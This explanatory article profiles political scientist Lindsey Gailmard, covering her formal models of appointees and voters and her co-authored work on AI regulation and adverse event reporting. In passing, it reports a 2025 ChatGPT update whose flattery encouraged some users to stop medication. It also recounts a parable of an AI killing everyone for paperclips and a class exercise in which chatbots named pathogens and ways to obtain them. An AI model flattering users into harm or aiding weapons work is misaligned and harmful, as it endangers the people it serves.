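# Lindsey A. Gailmard: political scientist at Stanford's RegLab

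## Education and doctoral research on political accountability, to 2024

Lindsey A. Gailmard, a political scientist at Stanford University's Regulation, Evaluation, and Governance Lab (RegLab), studies how politicians control government agencies. RegLab's page *Lindsey Gailmard* lists her as Research Manager, while Stanford's profile *Lindsey Anne Gailmard* lists her as Research Program Manager. Her dissertation and two of her journal articles use formal models, which are mathematical descriptions of how actors with stated goals and information choose and respond to one another. She has since written with colleagues about the regulation of artificial intelligence and about Congress's part in veterans' appeals.

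RegLab's engineers, data scientists, social scientists and lawyers work with public agencies, from federal departments to cities. According to RegLab's *About* page, the lab's work prompted an overhaul of tax auditing and mapped racial covenants (clauses in property deeds that barred people of certain races) across millions of records. Daniel E. Ho directs the lab. Stanford University also lists him as a professor of law and of political science, and as a senior fellow at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which publishes policy briefs jointly with RegLab. Gailmard is connected to HAI through such publications, including a 2025 brief on searching statutes with AI that she wrote with seven co-authors. The brief appears in *Other Writing*, Stanford University's list of Ho's shorter work. Her Stanford profile lists a post at RegLab but none at HAI.

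Gailmard earned a B.A. and an M.A. from the University of California, Berkeley, and a master's in public policy from the University of Chicago's Harris School. She earned her doctorate in social science at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), where Alexander V. Hirsch advised her. Caltech dates the degree 2024, but she defended her dissertation on 4 August 2023 and deposited it eleven days later. She then became a postdoctoral scholar with Ho.

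She is easy to confuse with Sean Gailmard, a professor at Berkeley who also earned his doctorate at Caltech, in 2002. Caltech Library's *Division of the Humanities and Social Sciences (HSS)* page lists his thesis, on models of bureaucracy, alongside hers. His research also centres on the executive branch, according to the University of California's *Systemwide Academic Congress* page.

### Reputation concerns

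Political scientists often describe government in terms of principals and agents. A principal, such as a voter or a president, gives a task to an agent, such as a legislator or a cabinet secretary. The agent may want something different from the principal or may not be very good at the job, and the principal cannot fully observe the agent's goals or ability. The usual remedy is accountability, in which the principal watches what happens and removes an agent who disappoints.

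In her dissertation, *Reputation and Accountability*, Gailmard (2024) asked how the possibility of losing a job affects an agent's behavior. Agents who can be removed want to look competent, but the actions that make them look competent do not always serve the principal. Gailmard calls the incentive to look competent a reputation concern. Presidential appointees want to seem like capable managers or real policy experts, while elected politicians want to seem competent to voters. Her third chapter argues that seeming competent to voters is not always an advantage.

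A simple example, with illustrative numbers that are not Gailmard's, shows where the concern comes from. Suppose a president thinks a new appointee is as likely to be skilled as weak. Skilled appointees carry out a policy successfully 80% of the time and weak ones 40% of the time. After a success, the president should put the chance that the appointee is skilled at 0.4 / (0.4 + 0.2), or two in three. After a failure, she should put it at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.3), or one in four. If any replacement has an even chance of being skilled, she should keep the appointee after a success and dismiss him after a failure. This rule is sensible, but an appointee who knows it will give up a good deal to achieve a success, and what he gives up may belong to the president.

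The legal scholars Gersen and Stephenson had already named the wider problem in *Over-Accountability*, which traces it to missing information. Even a rational principal who lacks some of the facts will sometimes reward the wrong action, and in those cases a stronger accountability mechanism makes the agent serve her worse. Gailmard's chapters on presidential appointees describe such cases. Her chapter on elections fits less well, because the majority of voters get more of what they want but society as a whole is worse off.

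### Appointees who manage

American federal agencies employ career civil servants, whom the law has protected from partisan dismissal since the Pendleton Act of 1883 and later reforms. Political appointees work above and alongside them and serve at the president's pleasure. The first two chapters of Gailmard's dissertation dispute the idea that the power to hire and fire appointees gives a president control over civil servants, by separating appointees according to the job they do.

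Some appointees supervise career staff directly, including Senate-confirmed officials and noncareer members of the Senior Executive Service, a corps of senior government managers. Gailmard argues that presidents choose these people mainly for management skill. Schedule C appointees hold confidential or policymaking posts under another appointee and can substitute their own knowledge for that of career staff. She argues that presidents choose them for policy expertise. Even after choosing either type of appointee, the president does not know exactly how able the person is. Her argument depends on this uncertainty, because a president who already knew an appointee's ability would learn nothing by watching him, and the appointee would have no reputation to protect.

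"Reputation and Capture" models how a political appointee manages career staff. Gailmard presented it in April 2023 at Caltech's *Ulric B. and Evelyn L. Bray Social Sciences Seminar* (2023) and also gave it as a practice job market talk at Caltech. In the model, the appointee sets a policy, and a bureaucrat then decides how much effort to put into carrying it out. The bureaucrat cooperates more readily when the policy is closer to the career staff's own views. The president sees the policy and whether it was implemented successfully, and must judge the appointee's skill from those two facts without knowing how hard the staff were to manage.

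The appointee can therefore get the policy through by giving the career staff more of what they want, which makes them work harder. The president then thinks better of him. Gailmard finds that in equilibrium, where no player gains by changing course alone, both talented and weak appointees may make extra concessions for the sake of their reputations, even when they want exactly the same policy as the president.

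That last point is surprising, but an example with made-up numbers shows how it works. Suppose policies lie on a scale where 0 is the president's ideal and 10 is the career staff's. A policy that succeeds is worth 10 minus its distance from 0, and a failure is worth nothing. A policy at 2 succeeds 75% of the time, for an expected value of 6. A policy at 4 succeeds 90% of the time, for an expected value of 5.4, so the president prefers the policy at 2. The appointee agrees with her about all of this, but he also values his job at 6 and keeps it only if implementation succeeds. For him the policy at 2 is worth 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 and the policy at 4 is worth 5.4 + 5.4 = 10.8, so he concedes to the career staff and chooses the policy at 4.

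The president sees the policy but does not punish the concession itself, because some management problems are hard and call for a compromise, and she cannot tell those from the easy ones. Nor is a concession clear evidence of a weak manager if talented managers make them too. Choosing a more loyal appointee will not help, since the appointee in the example is already as loyal as anyone could be.

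### Appointees who make policy

The distortion is reversed for policy experts. *The politics of presidential removals* (Gailmard, 2025) analyzes this case. The *Journal of Law, Economics, and Organization* published the article online in 2024 and in print in 2025. Its set-up and result correspond to the dissertation's argument about appointees in policymaking posts.

Here the appointee must choose how far to rely on career staff who know the subject. An expert needs less of their help. A nonexpert would make better policy by relying on them, but the president is unsure of her appointee's expertise and judges it by how involved he is in policymaking. Relying on staff makes him look ignorant, so a nonexpert has a reason to exclude them and decide the matter himself, hoping to pass for an expert. If he does, the president gets policy that no one with expertise has shaped.

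Gailmard's main result is that a president may do better by appointing a nonally than an ally, someone who shares the president's policy views. The nonexperts most tempted to bluff are those more closely aligned with the president, and appointing a nonally commits the president to dismissing even experts some of the time.

Another example may help show how a president can gain from firing good people. Suppose an appointee's job is worth 10 to him, and deciding policy in ignorance makes him worse off by 4, because he too dislikes bad policy. If he admits he needs the staff, he loses the job. An ally who passes for an expert is certain to stay, so bluffing gains him 10 − 4 = 6. A nonally who passes for an expert stays only three times in ten, because the president is often tempted to replace him with someone closer to her views. Bluffing gains him 3 − 4 = −1, so he consults the staff, and the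 president gets a better-informed policy.

Appointing a nonally commits the president because it makes her threat of dismissal believable. If she announced that she would sometimes dismiss expert allies, nobody would believe her, since she would want to keep them when the moment came. But a nonally disagrees with her, and she loses some genuine experts, which is presumably why Gailmard claims only that presidents *may* have reason to choose one.

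In her dissertation, Gailmard concluded that appointment and removal powers cannot relieve these limits on presidential control, and that a president who delegates at all inevitably loses some control. The article on removals is slightly more hopeful, since in it a well-chosen appointment does improve the president's control. The two are compatible if the dissertation is read as ruling out a full solution and the article as offering a partial one with a drawback. In her account, even this partial solution does not extend to appointees who manage, because the threat of removal creates the incentive to concede and shared policy views do not eliminate it.

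The "Reputation and Capture" model shows how sensible people would behave under fairly simple conditions, but not how often officials in Washington behave that way. In the model, the president learns about her appointee from one policy and one outcome. Real presidents also hear from White House staff, budget officials, members of Congress and the press, and anything that told them how hard the appointee's problem was would weaken his reason to over-concede. The predictions can still be tested. If Gailmard is right, managers will tend to defer too much to career staff and policy advisers will tend to defer too little, so a study that found the same error in both groups would count against her.

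The University of Chicago's Center for Effective Government, summarising existing research, reports that programs under political appointees perform worse than others on a range of measures. It attributes this to frequent vacancies and less qualified leaders. Gailmard's mechanism requires neither, since her talented managers make concessions too. Both explanations could be true at once, and a low performance score alone would not be enough to distinguish them.

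The question has become more pressing since the Trump administration moved to reclassify many career civil servants as political appointees, a plan known as Schedule F. Gailmard's models do not settle whether that would give a president more control. Career staff who feared dismissal might cooperate without concessions, which would ease the manager's problem. But they would also acquire reputations to protect, and so face the same temptation to look competent in ways that hurt the president.

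### Voters who prefer the less competent candidate

The third chapter moves from the executive branch to elections. Gailmard adapted it from *Electoral accountability and political competence* (2022), her first article in the *Journal of Theoretical Politics*. She described conditions under which it is rational for voters to vote against competence in a politician. Most research treats competence as something voters should want, which makes such votes look irrational.

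The principal is now a majority of voters and the agent is an incumbent politician. Politicians in the model prefer particularistic policies, which benefit a narrow group. Voters can learn something about the incumbent's competence from the policy he chooses, and the majority decides whether to keep or replace him. If special interests are strong enough, voters in the majority expect a competent politician to use his skill against them, so they prefer an incompetent one.

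In another example with invented numbers, a project would leave the majority worse off by 10 and a narrow group better off by 15. A competent politician would get it through with probability 0.9, and a less competent one with probability 0.4. The majority's expected loss is 9 with the competent politician and 4 with the less competent one, so it votes for the less competent one. But society as a whole would gain 15 − 10 = 5 from the project, so its expected gain is 4.5 with the competent politician and 2 with the other. The majority's self-interested vote therefore reduces society's expected gain by 2.5.

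A slight extension of the example shows what counts as "strong enough." Suppose a politician pursues the narrow project with probability *s*, and otherwise pursues a different project worth 10 to the majority. If he succeeds at whatever he tries with probability *p*, the majority can expect 10*p*(1 − 2*s*). When *s* is below one half, this rises with *p*, so voters want the abler candidate. When *s* is above one half, it falls with *p*, and voters prefer the less able candidate because they expect him to use any ability mostly on the narrow project.

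Gailmard found that the majority's efforts to regain control can lead politicians to choose inefficient policies, for instance by passing up a reform that would benefit society overall. They can also lead voters to choose inefficient candidates, as in the example. The result can be bad even if politicians choose the policies that are best for society, because voters may learn more from those choices about who is competent, and the majority can then pick out the inept more reliably.

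In the same example, information can hurt society. If voters could not tell the two candidates apart and chose at random, the majority's expected loss would be 6.5 and society's expected gain 3.25. When voters can tell them apart, they always choose the less competent candidate, which reduces the majority's loss to 4 and society's gain to 2.

This sets Gailmard's work apart from other research on the harms of accountability. Ashworth, Bueno de Mesquita and Friedenberg (2017), in *Accountability and Information in Elections*, noted that elections are supposed both to make politicians work hard and to let voters keep the good ones. They showed that stronger incentives to work can make it harder for voters to learn what a politician is like, which may leave voters worse off. In Gailmard's model, harm can instead come from voters learning more, because the majority uses what it learns against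 everyone else.

Mizuno and Okazawa addressed the same puzzle in *Why do voters elect less qualified candidates?* (2022), published in the next issue of the same journal. Starting from a standard two-period model of elections, they derived the demand for incompetent politicians from how competence affects accountability, whereas Gailmard had started from the strength of special interests.

Her conclusion also depends on the majority and the narrow group being unable to strike a bargain. In the illustration, the group could give the majority 12 of its 15 and keep 3. The majority would then gain 2 from the project instead of losing 10, and would want the most competent politician it could find. Such bargains do happen in politics, through taxes and side deals in legislation, but the majority has to trust that the payment will arrive, and a public that thinks special interests run the government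 has little reason to trust that.

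## The move into AI governance, 2023–2024

Gailmard was publishing on AI by November 2023, three months after defending her dissertation. President Biden had signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October, giving federal agencies a long list of tasks on the safety, use and development of AI. As a postdoctoral scholar at RegLab, Gailmard co-wrote two analyses of the order for HAI. The second came out on 16 November, one day after a policy brief on AI regulation that listed her third among eleven authors.

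Gailmard's move into AI governance was a smaller change than it looks. In her dissertation, she asked how far a president can control the people who carry out his policies. A similar question arose in AI governance, because a president had just told dozens of agencies what to do and someone had to check whether they did it.

### Tracking President Biden's executive order

In the first analysis, Stanford HAI's *Decoding the White House AI Executive Order’s Achievements*, Gailmard and her seven co-authors welcomed the order as a major step forward but questioned how it selected AI models for scrutiny. The order required companies to report safety-test results for general-purpose models trained with at least 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps a computer performs. One estimate put GPT-4, a leading model of the time, at 2.1 × 10^25, about a fifth of that. They questioned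 why the amount of computing should matter more than demonstrated harm, pointing out that programs that search for toxic chemicals need far less computing and could do much more damage. The order did set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences, which partly answers their objection.

They also wondered whether agencies could do the work. Under earlier orders on AI, 47% of agencies had failed to file the required inventories of their AI systems.

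The tracker was a spreadsheet with one line for each of the order's 150 requirements, showing the body responsible, any deadline, and any duty to consult the public or report. Stanford HAI's *By the Numbers* (2023), which Gailmard wrote with eight colleagues, reported that more than 50 federal bodies had tasks to lead. The Executive Office of the President had the most (25), followed by the Department of Commerce (24). The largest group of requirements by topic, 21 in all, dealt with bringing AI experts into government and keeping them there.

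About 72% of the requirements had deadlines, and 94% of those deadlines fell within a year. Safety was treated most urgently, with deadlines for 90% of the requirements in its section, compared with 50% in the sections on workers and on privacy. Earlier research at HAI and RegLab had found that agencies verifiably completed tasks with deadlines at a considerably higher rate than tasks without them. Deadlines may not be the whole cause, since a White House can most safely set them for work that agencies have already begun. The authors suspected that many of the order's tasks were already under way.

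They also warned that a new president might revoke the order. President Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, and Stanford HAI stopped maintaining the tracker. It had last updated the status of the requirements in June 2024. According to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*, agencies improved at complying with AI requirements and reporting on them during the years Stanford's scholars tracked them. This is Stanford's assessment of agencies it was tracking, and they may have improved for reasons other than the tracking.

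### The regulatory alignment problem

*The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem* (Guha, Lawrence and colleagues, 2023), a policy brief, made a broader argument. It summarized a long article that the *George Washington Law Review* published in December 2024. Neel Guha and Christie M. Lawrence were lead authors on both, though all eleven authors share the arguments. Guha was studying for both a law degree and a doctorate in computer science, and Lawrence had trained in law and public policy. Among the other nine, Rishi Bommasani, Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Percy Liang are computer scientists, while Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Colleen Honigsberg are legal scholars. Gailmard and Ho brought political science, and Kit Rodolfa and Faiz Surani were researchers at RegLab.

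AI researchers use the phrase "alignment problem" for the worry that an AI system will pursue something other than what people want. In a well-known parable, a chief executive who wants a productive company runs short of paperclips and tells a powerful AI to make as many as possible, and the AI kills everyone to get more raw material. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, argued that lawmakers can fail in much the same way. A rule may not capture the value a lawmaker wrote it to promote, or companies may obey it in a way that defeats its purpose. The paper calls this "regulatory mismatch," a term taken from Stephen Breyer, or "vertical misalignment."

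Their example is the 80% rule in hiring. Guidance from the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces federal laws against job discrimination, treats it as a warning sign if an employer selects a protected group at less than 80% of the majority's rate. If half of the male applicants are selected, at least 40% of the women should be. Many companies have turned this guidance into a target for their hiring software. A common way to hit the target is to make the software ignore any information that correlates strongly with race or sex. But some of that information may be the best available predictor of job performance, and a system that scores people inaccurately is not obviously fairer. The brief adds that software that strictly enforces the 80% figure starts to look like a quota, which antidiscrimination law disfavors.

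Value conflict, or horizontal misalignment, arises when two worthwhile goals interfere with each other. For example, an agency needs to know people's race to find out whether a program treats racial groups differently, but the Privacy Act of 1974 requires federal agencies to collect as little personal information as they can. When a later executive order required agencies to assess racial equity, 21 of 25 reported that data problems hindered this work. This conflict has been called the privacy-bias trade-off. Better drafting might fix a mismatch, but a value conflict remains even when everyone complies perfectly, so somebody has to decide which goal takes priority.

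A regulation must also be possible to carry out. Gailmard and her coauthors ask whether the necessary technology exists and whether the government has the people and powers to enforce the rule. The government's ability to enforce rules is a concern throughout the article, because fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs were going into government.

### Four ways to regulate AI

Disclosure rules make companies tell the public how an AI system performs, what data it learned from, or why it reached a particular decision. These rules can be hard to follow because some of the information may not exist. Researchers do not agree on how to explain a large model's outputs, and a developer who must list a system's future harms can only guess. An agency also has to know what to ask for and how to check the answers. When a Stanford team set out to list the federal government's uses of AI, about thirty students needed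 more than a year. Agencies later had to publish such lists, but at most half of the agencies with demonstrable uses did so. Customs and Border Protection at first refused to count its face scanning as AI.

Disclosure requirements can also have unintended effects. A developer who must explain every decision may switch to a less accurate model that is easier to explain. Small firms have the most trouble with the paperwork. Guha and colleagues also cite Fernando Luco's research on gasoline prices, which found that compulsory disclosure weakened competition because stations could coordinate more easily.

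Registration requires developers to send the information to the government, often with a ban on unregistered models. Regulators then have to decide which models to cover. Several proposals use size or computing power as a stand-in for danger. Gailmard and her coauthors think this is a poor measure, because researchers keep getting similar abilities out of smaller models and a developer can make a model more capable after release by training it further or connecting it to other software. Broad criteria would cover a huge number of models. Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, held more than 120,000 when they wrote the paper. Narrow criteria would encourage developers to find ways around them, much as Nvidia responded to a US ban on exporting powerful chips to China by designing a slower one that fell just under the limit.

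Clinical trial reporting is a discouraging precedent. Sponsors must record their results in a federal database, but almost 55% of trials in one sample had broken the reporting rules. Officials could fine the sponsors but avoided doing so. A burdensome registration rule could even reduce what the government knows about large models, because much of that knowledge comes from academic and open-source researchers, who would find the rule hardest to meet.

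Licensing bars developers from building or releasing a system until the government approves it. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked the Senate for such a regime in 2023, and several senators proposed versions of it. Approval requires a standard, and standards work best when regulators know what a product is for. Car crash tests, for example, imitate real crashes. An equivalent test is hard to define for a general-purpose model, which has no single intended use. Developers also update their models constantly, so a regulator would have to decide which updates need a new license.

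The article reports one AI licensing scheme that works, the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) approval of medical devices. By August 2024 the agency had approved 950 devices that use AI. But these devices do narrow jobs, and the FDA has still had to experiment with approving some future changes in advance. The authors worry more that licensing favors established companies, which can afford it when newcomers often cannot. As a warning, they cite pharmaceuticals, where the median cost of bringing a new drug to market was $1.141 billion. They suggest that some of the AI companies that asked for licensing may have been responding to growing competition.

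Audits check whether a system meets a law or standard. Most qualities that people want in AI, such as fairness, have no agreed standard, and writing one is slow. For example, federal researchers began work on automated fingerprint matching in 1967 and published a standard for fingerprint ridges in 1986. Despite the lack of a standard, New York City passed a law requiring bias audits of hiring software, then twice postponed enforcement while it worked out what an audit had to contain.

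Auditors must also be independent of the companies they examine. Randomized trials of environmental audits found that auditors reported more truthfully when the company they inspected did not pay them. AI companies have kept more control over their audits. HireVue, which sells hiring software, advertised that it had passed a civil rights audit but required people to sign a nondisclosure agreement before reading it. Another vendor, Pymetrics, framed the questions for its own audit and then lobbied for the New York law. Even honest audits cost money, which burdens small companies most, and an auditor who insists on privacy may leave a company without the data it needs to test for bias.

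These four categories overlap in practice. If a company must pass a government-reviewed audit before it releases a model, the audit is effectively a license. A disclosure rule that is expensive enough to follow will keep small developers out, just as a license would. Guha and colleagues therefore advise policymakers to start from the problem they want to solve and worry less about which type of regulation to choose.

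### What the authors recommend

They make four recommendations. The first is adverse event reporting, in which the government collects reports of harms and near misses after a product is in use, so that it learns about risks that only companies now see.

The second is independent auditing under government oversight. Their model is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect the firms that audit public companies. Research has linked its inspections to better audits, but the board still expected to find deficiencies in 40% of the audits it inspected in 2022.

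Third, Guha and colleagues argue in the brief that Congress should strengthen the agencies that already regulate AI, at least eight by their count, instead of creating a single AI regulator. A new agency would have to take powers from the others or coordinate with them. Their example is the Department of Homeland Security, which many people, including some of its former officials, blame for making coordination harder.

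Finally, policymakers should face the trade-offs themselves. If Congress says only that AI must be "fair" or "safe", then companies, standards bodies and civil servants will decide what the words mean and therefore which values take priority. Gailmard and her co-authors admit that if Congress is asked to be more specific, it may fail to agree on the details and pass nothing, as had happened with privacy for a decade.

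### The dispute over licensing

Advocates of licensing worry mostly about irreversible harms. Guha and colleagues take *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, as a leading example. The paper concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, which might have abilities that threaten public safety. Anderljung and colleagues suggested that when the risk is severe enough, a developer should need a license to deploy such a model widely, much as a drug company needs approval for a drug. They also saw a case for licensing development, because someone might steal a model or its owner might use it without releasing it.

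Much of the article's evidence does not apply to this proposal. An agency that licensed only a handful of the largest developers would not have to process 120,000 models and would have no reason to burden a university laboratory. The article argues in response that the number of licensed developers would grow as smaller models caught up, which is probably right. But if dangerous abilities tend to appear first in the largest models, examining those models would give the agency at least some warning before the abilities spread.

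Their objection about standards is harder to answer, because nobody can hold a model to a test that does not exist. People who take drug-style approval seriously have run into the same difficulty. In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Daniel Carpenter and Carson Ezell thought that simply copying drug approval would work badly for frontier AI, partly because the "product" is hard to define and partly because nobody can reliably estimate how likely the harms are. They were more hopeful that better testing and experience with other kinds of AI regulation would reduce these problems over time.

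Much of the disagreement is about timing. Guha and colleagues want the government to learn about AI's risks before it regulates heavily. This makes sense if the early harms are small and regulators can learn from them. If the first serious incident is a catastrophe, a report about it will come too late, and only a check before release could have helped. The article does not establish which kind of harm to expect. It also describes the drawbacks of acting in much more detail than those of waiting, so a reader can accept nearly all of the former and still think an imperfect license is better than none.

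The analysis leaves out political feasibility, which the authors call an important caveat. Lawmakers often settle for a flawed rule because a better one cannot get the votes. The omission is large, particularly for a team that includes political scientists, although the article already runs to 85 pages. The executive order's fate suggests how much feasibility matters, since the order lasted less than fifteen months even though agencies had deadlines under it and had started work.

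The article is most clearly out of date on biological weapons. In 2023 Emily Soice and colleagues described a class exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which students without scientific training asked chatbots for help in causing a pandemic. Within an hour the chatbots had named four candidate pathogens and suggested ways to obtain them. Guha and colleagues compared these answers with Wikipedia entries and judged the two substantially similar. They concluded that the added risk from language models was "still unclear", and that tighter control of laboratories and suppliers might do more good than restrictions on AI.

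That was a fair reading of the models of 2023. But in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI put stronger safeguards on new models because their own tests could no longer rule out that the models would meaningfully help a novice develop a biological weapon. Official assessments from 2025 and 2026 also describe the risk as serious, though they note uncertainty about how much a chatbot's advice helps in a real laboratory. The comparison with Wikipedia does little to settle this, because an encyclopedia cannot help someone troubleshoot a failed experiment. The advice about laboratories and suppliers would still help whether or not an attacker used AI, but it now looks more like an addition to controls on the models than a replacement for them.

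## Reporting AI harms and advising California, 2025–2026

Adverse event reporting was one of four proposals that Gailmard and her co-authors made in 2023. By 2025 it was her main subject in AI policy. On 30 June she published a short brief about it with her Stanford colleague Drew Spence and Daniel E. Ho, and in October the three published a longer conference paper with Christie Lawrence. A working group that Gailmard assisted also finished a report on AI for California's governor that June. In September the state enacted a law that requires AI companies to report certain incidents.

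In the Stanford HAI brief *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and Ho argue that testing AI models before release often misses the most serious problems, which appear only once people use the models. By then, most of the information about these problems is privately held. They cite social media as a warning. Platforms did not have to monitor or report harms systematically, so policymakers saw problems such as damage to mental health only when they had become crises.

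### Four obstacles to regulation

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues identified four obstacles to regulating AI in the United States, including uncertainty about the risks. Regulators can ask about known unknowns, such as how a model will behave in a hospital, but not about unknown unknowns, such as an ability nobody expected the model to have. Companies that adapt a general-purpose model may add risks, for instance by weakening its safety features.

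Developers also know much more than regulators. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, warned publicly in 2023 that AI might help people make biological weapons, but the evidence came from internal studies that the company had not released. Public companies mention AI risks in their financial filings, but usually in terms too general to be useful, and some exaggerate how much AI they use.

Politics is another obstacle, because debates tend to set safety against innovation. This gives companies a reason to resist regulation or lobby for rules that hurt their competitors. Finally, agencies lack money and staff. The US AI Safety Institute had a budget of $10 million for fiscal year 2024, while Amazon put $4 billion, 400 times as much, into Anthropic in a single investment.

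Reports of actual harms would reduce uncertainty and give regulators some of the information developers have. It is less clear that they would ease political disagreement. Gailmard and her co-authors suggest that ideology has more influence when facts are missing, but a legislator who opposes regulating AI may well oppose collecting the facts too. They answer that agencies could do much of the work under their existing powers. The FDA, for example, could collect reports of AI failures in medical devices through its existing systems.

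### How the reporting system would work

Gailmard and colleagues define an adverse event system as a passive one, in which the government, alone or with a partner, waits for reports and collects them in one place. Setting one up requires deciding which events count, what a report contains, who files it and how soon, who may read it, and what happens to people who report or fail to report.

To answer those questions, they compiled 21 studies of American reporting systems in public health, transportation and digital safety. They drew five design features from these studies: a clear definition of reportable events, continuous evaluation, penalties and liability protections, a mix of mandatory and voluntary reporting, and access to the data. They then looked for these features in 11 existing systems.

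Their central proposal is a two-tier system. The main AI developers would have to report a narrow class of severe events, such as safety-critical failures, malicious behavior that emerges in a model, and security breaches. Everyone else, including companies that build products on the models and people who use them, could report less serious harms voluntarily. A broad initial mandate would overwhelm the agency with trivial reports. The agency would widen the definition later as it learned, much as California has amended its data breach law several times to cover new kinds of sensitive information, such as biometric identifiers.

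Drug safety is the precedent for combining the tiers. More than 100 people died in the 1930s after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, a medicine its maker had sold without safety testing. Congress responded in 1938 by requiring evidence of safety before a drug went on sale, and in 1962 it required companies to report adverse reactions afterward. Manufacturers must still report these reactions to the FDA, and doctors and patients can report them voluntarily. The reports let the FDA find harms it did not predict, and it opens its database to outside researchers. In a related project that began in 1998, academics working with regulators identified reactions to cancer drugs and anticoagulants that clinical trials had missed.

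Aviation is the precedent for protecting people who report. NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System with the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The system shields people who report near misses and other safety incidents from civil liability and from FAA enforcement, including suspension of their flying certificates. For AI, Gailmard and colleagues suggest a "safe harbor," under which regulators would not punish a company that reported promptly and openly, unless it had been willfully negligent or committed misconduct.

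Gailmard had studied a similar problem in her dissertation, where appointees who fear for their jobs act to look competent. A company that fears for its reputation has the simpler option of saying nothing. In an invented example, reporting a serious failure costs a company $5 million in fines and lost business. If the company keeps quiet, there is a one-in-five chance that the failure comes out anyway and costs $15 million. Silence costs $3 million on average, so the company stays silent. A safe harbor that cuts the cost of an honest report to $2 million makes reporting cheaper. So does a penalty for concealment that raises the cost of getting caught to $30 million, because silence then costs $6 million on average. Gailmard and colleagues want both protections and penalties, though they leave open whether the protection should extend to lawsuits by people whom an AI system has hurt, which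 would be a much larger concession.

The evidence shows that governments can run such systems. It is weaker on which features make them work, since listing the features of 11 systems does not show what would have happened without those features. Some of the most impressive figures also come from programs that look for problems instead of waiting for reports. The federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, monitored government networks and found and helped fix more than 25 million weaknesses in them. The Vaccine Safety Datalink, one of the 11, searches medical records for signs of trouble. These examples may support active monitoring more than adverse event reporting.

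### What a count of reports can show

Gailmard and colleagues acknowledge that regulators cannot judge the size of a risk from the number of reports unless they also know how often people use the product. Suppose one AI system generates 50 reports in 1,000,000 uses and another generates 20 in 50,000. The second has fewer reports but a rate eight times as high, at 40 per 100,000 uses compared with 5. Developers would therefore have to give regulators usage figures, which they may guard more closely than information about an occasional accident.

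Even good usage figures would not be enough to establish the true rates of harm, because people do not report every harm. If users of the first system report one harm in 80 and users of the second report one in 10, both systems have the same true rate, 4 harms per 1,000 uses. Gailmard and colleagues add that people can report only what they recognize as a reportable event. They recommend clear criteria, simple forms, and lighter duties for reporters with less technical skill or less access to the model.

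The remaining limitations they discuss concern scope. A system for reporting AI harms must work alongside the existing systems for medicine, consumer products and cybersecurity, or companies will have to report the same event several times. A narrow list of severe events may also draw scarce resources toward speculative dangers and away from familiar ones such as bias. They reply that bias still matters, but that a narrow start balances the value of reports against the burden of filing and investigating them. This is a fair defense of starting with a limited list, though it leaves bias for others to address.

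In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai, Raji and colleagues (2025) propose letting anyone affected by a particular AI system report a bad experience with it. An administrator would combine the reports over time and act when a pattern emerges. Inioluwa Deborah Raji had also worked with Gailmard on the 2023 article about AI regulation.

Their main example is an April 2025 update to ChatGPT that made it so agreeable that it encouraged some users to stop taking their medication. Complaints spread on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. A rule about severe events might have missed the problem, because the pattern could be alarming without any single conversation being a disaster. Dai and colleagues add that the public was lucky, because excessive flattery is funny and easy to post about, while a fault that affects only a few people may never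 go viral.

They also show why storing complaints is not enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau forwards each complaint about a bank to that bank and requires a response, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that came from studying the complaints together. Officials do, by contrast, monitor the federal vaccine database for side effects that appear more often than expected, but analysts were slow to notice that heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination was concentrated in younger men. Dai and colleagues think that dividing the reports by age and sex from the start would have revealed this pattern sooner.

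The two designs fit together reasonably well. A mandate can force a company to disclose information it would prefer to keep, and reports from ordinary users can expose problems the company has not noticed. The main disagreement is over who should run the system. Gailmard and her co-authors want the government to run it, while Dai and colleagues would also accept a hospital, an activist group or the developer itself. A developer can fix a fault fastest, but Dai and colleagues concede that it can also ignore the results.

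### Fairness without a known context

Bias is hard to detect through complaints because the people affected often see only their own case. A rejected job applicant, for example, can't see the pattern across thousands of applicants. Raman, Shen and colleagues make this point about adverse event reporting in *Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025), noting that people who suffer a pervasive harm may not realize it has affected them. Gailmard was the fourth of the paper's seven authors, who also included Ho and Rishi Bommasani.

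They address an apparent paradox. Researchers broadly agree that fairness depends on context, but a general-purpose model has no particular context. Rules that require a fair result, such as the 80% rule for hiring, therefore have nothing definite to apply to. Developers also cannot simply remove the bias in advance, because a model that never produces racist language might be useless for finding racist clauses in old property deeds, as RegLab has done.

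Raman and colleagues instead propose rules for gathering information. They divide the duties between providers, which make a model available to others, and deployers, which build it into a product or use it in their own operations. Providers should disclose which companies use their models and in what fields, and should pay for research into how biases persist from training to final use. Deployers should disclose what they use AI for, how they personalize its answers, and which social groups their users belong to. Some of this information would go only to auditors or agencies.

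Deployers should also test their systems in several ways. Raman and colleagues sort evaluations into eight types by whether they happen before or after release, use real or artificial data, and come from inside or outside the company. Incident reporting is the type that happens after release, uses real data and comes from outsiders. None of the eight is enough alone. Speech recognition software, for example, makes more errors with speakers of African American Vernacular English. A benchmark can measure that gap, but only a study of an actual courtroom can show whether the errors enter the official record and affect a case.

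The paper reviews existing research and reports no new experiment. As evidence that disclosure changes behavior, Raman and colleagues offer only what they call "a handful of examples," such as audits of predictive policing that led to public outcry and the suspension of some systems. They accept that publicity may accomplish little without a means of redress. Their proposals also face the objections that Gailmard and others raised to disclosure rules in 2023, and Raman and colleagues acknowledge that private companies, like federal agencies, would struggle to list their uses of AI. Collecting data on users' race or sexuality may put vulnerable people at risk, so they recommend gathering as little as possible and keeping it separate from other records.

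### The California report

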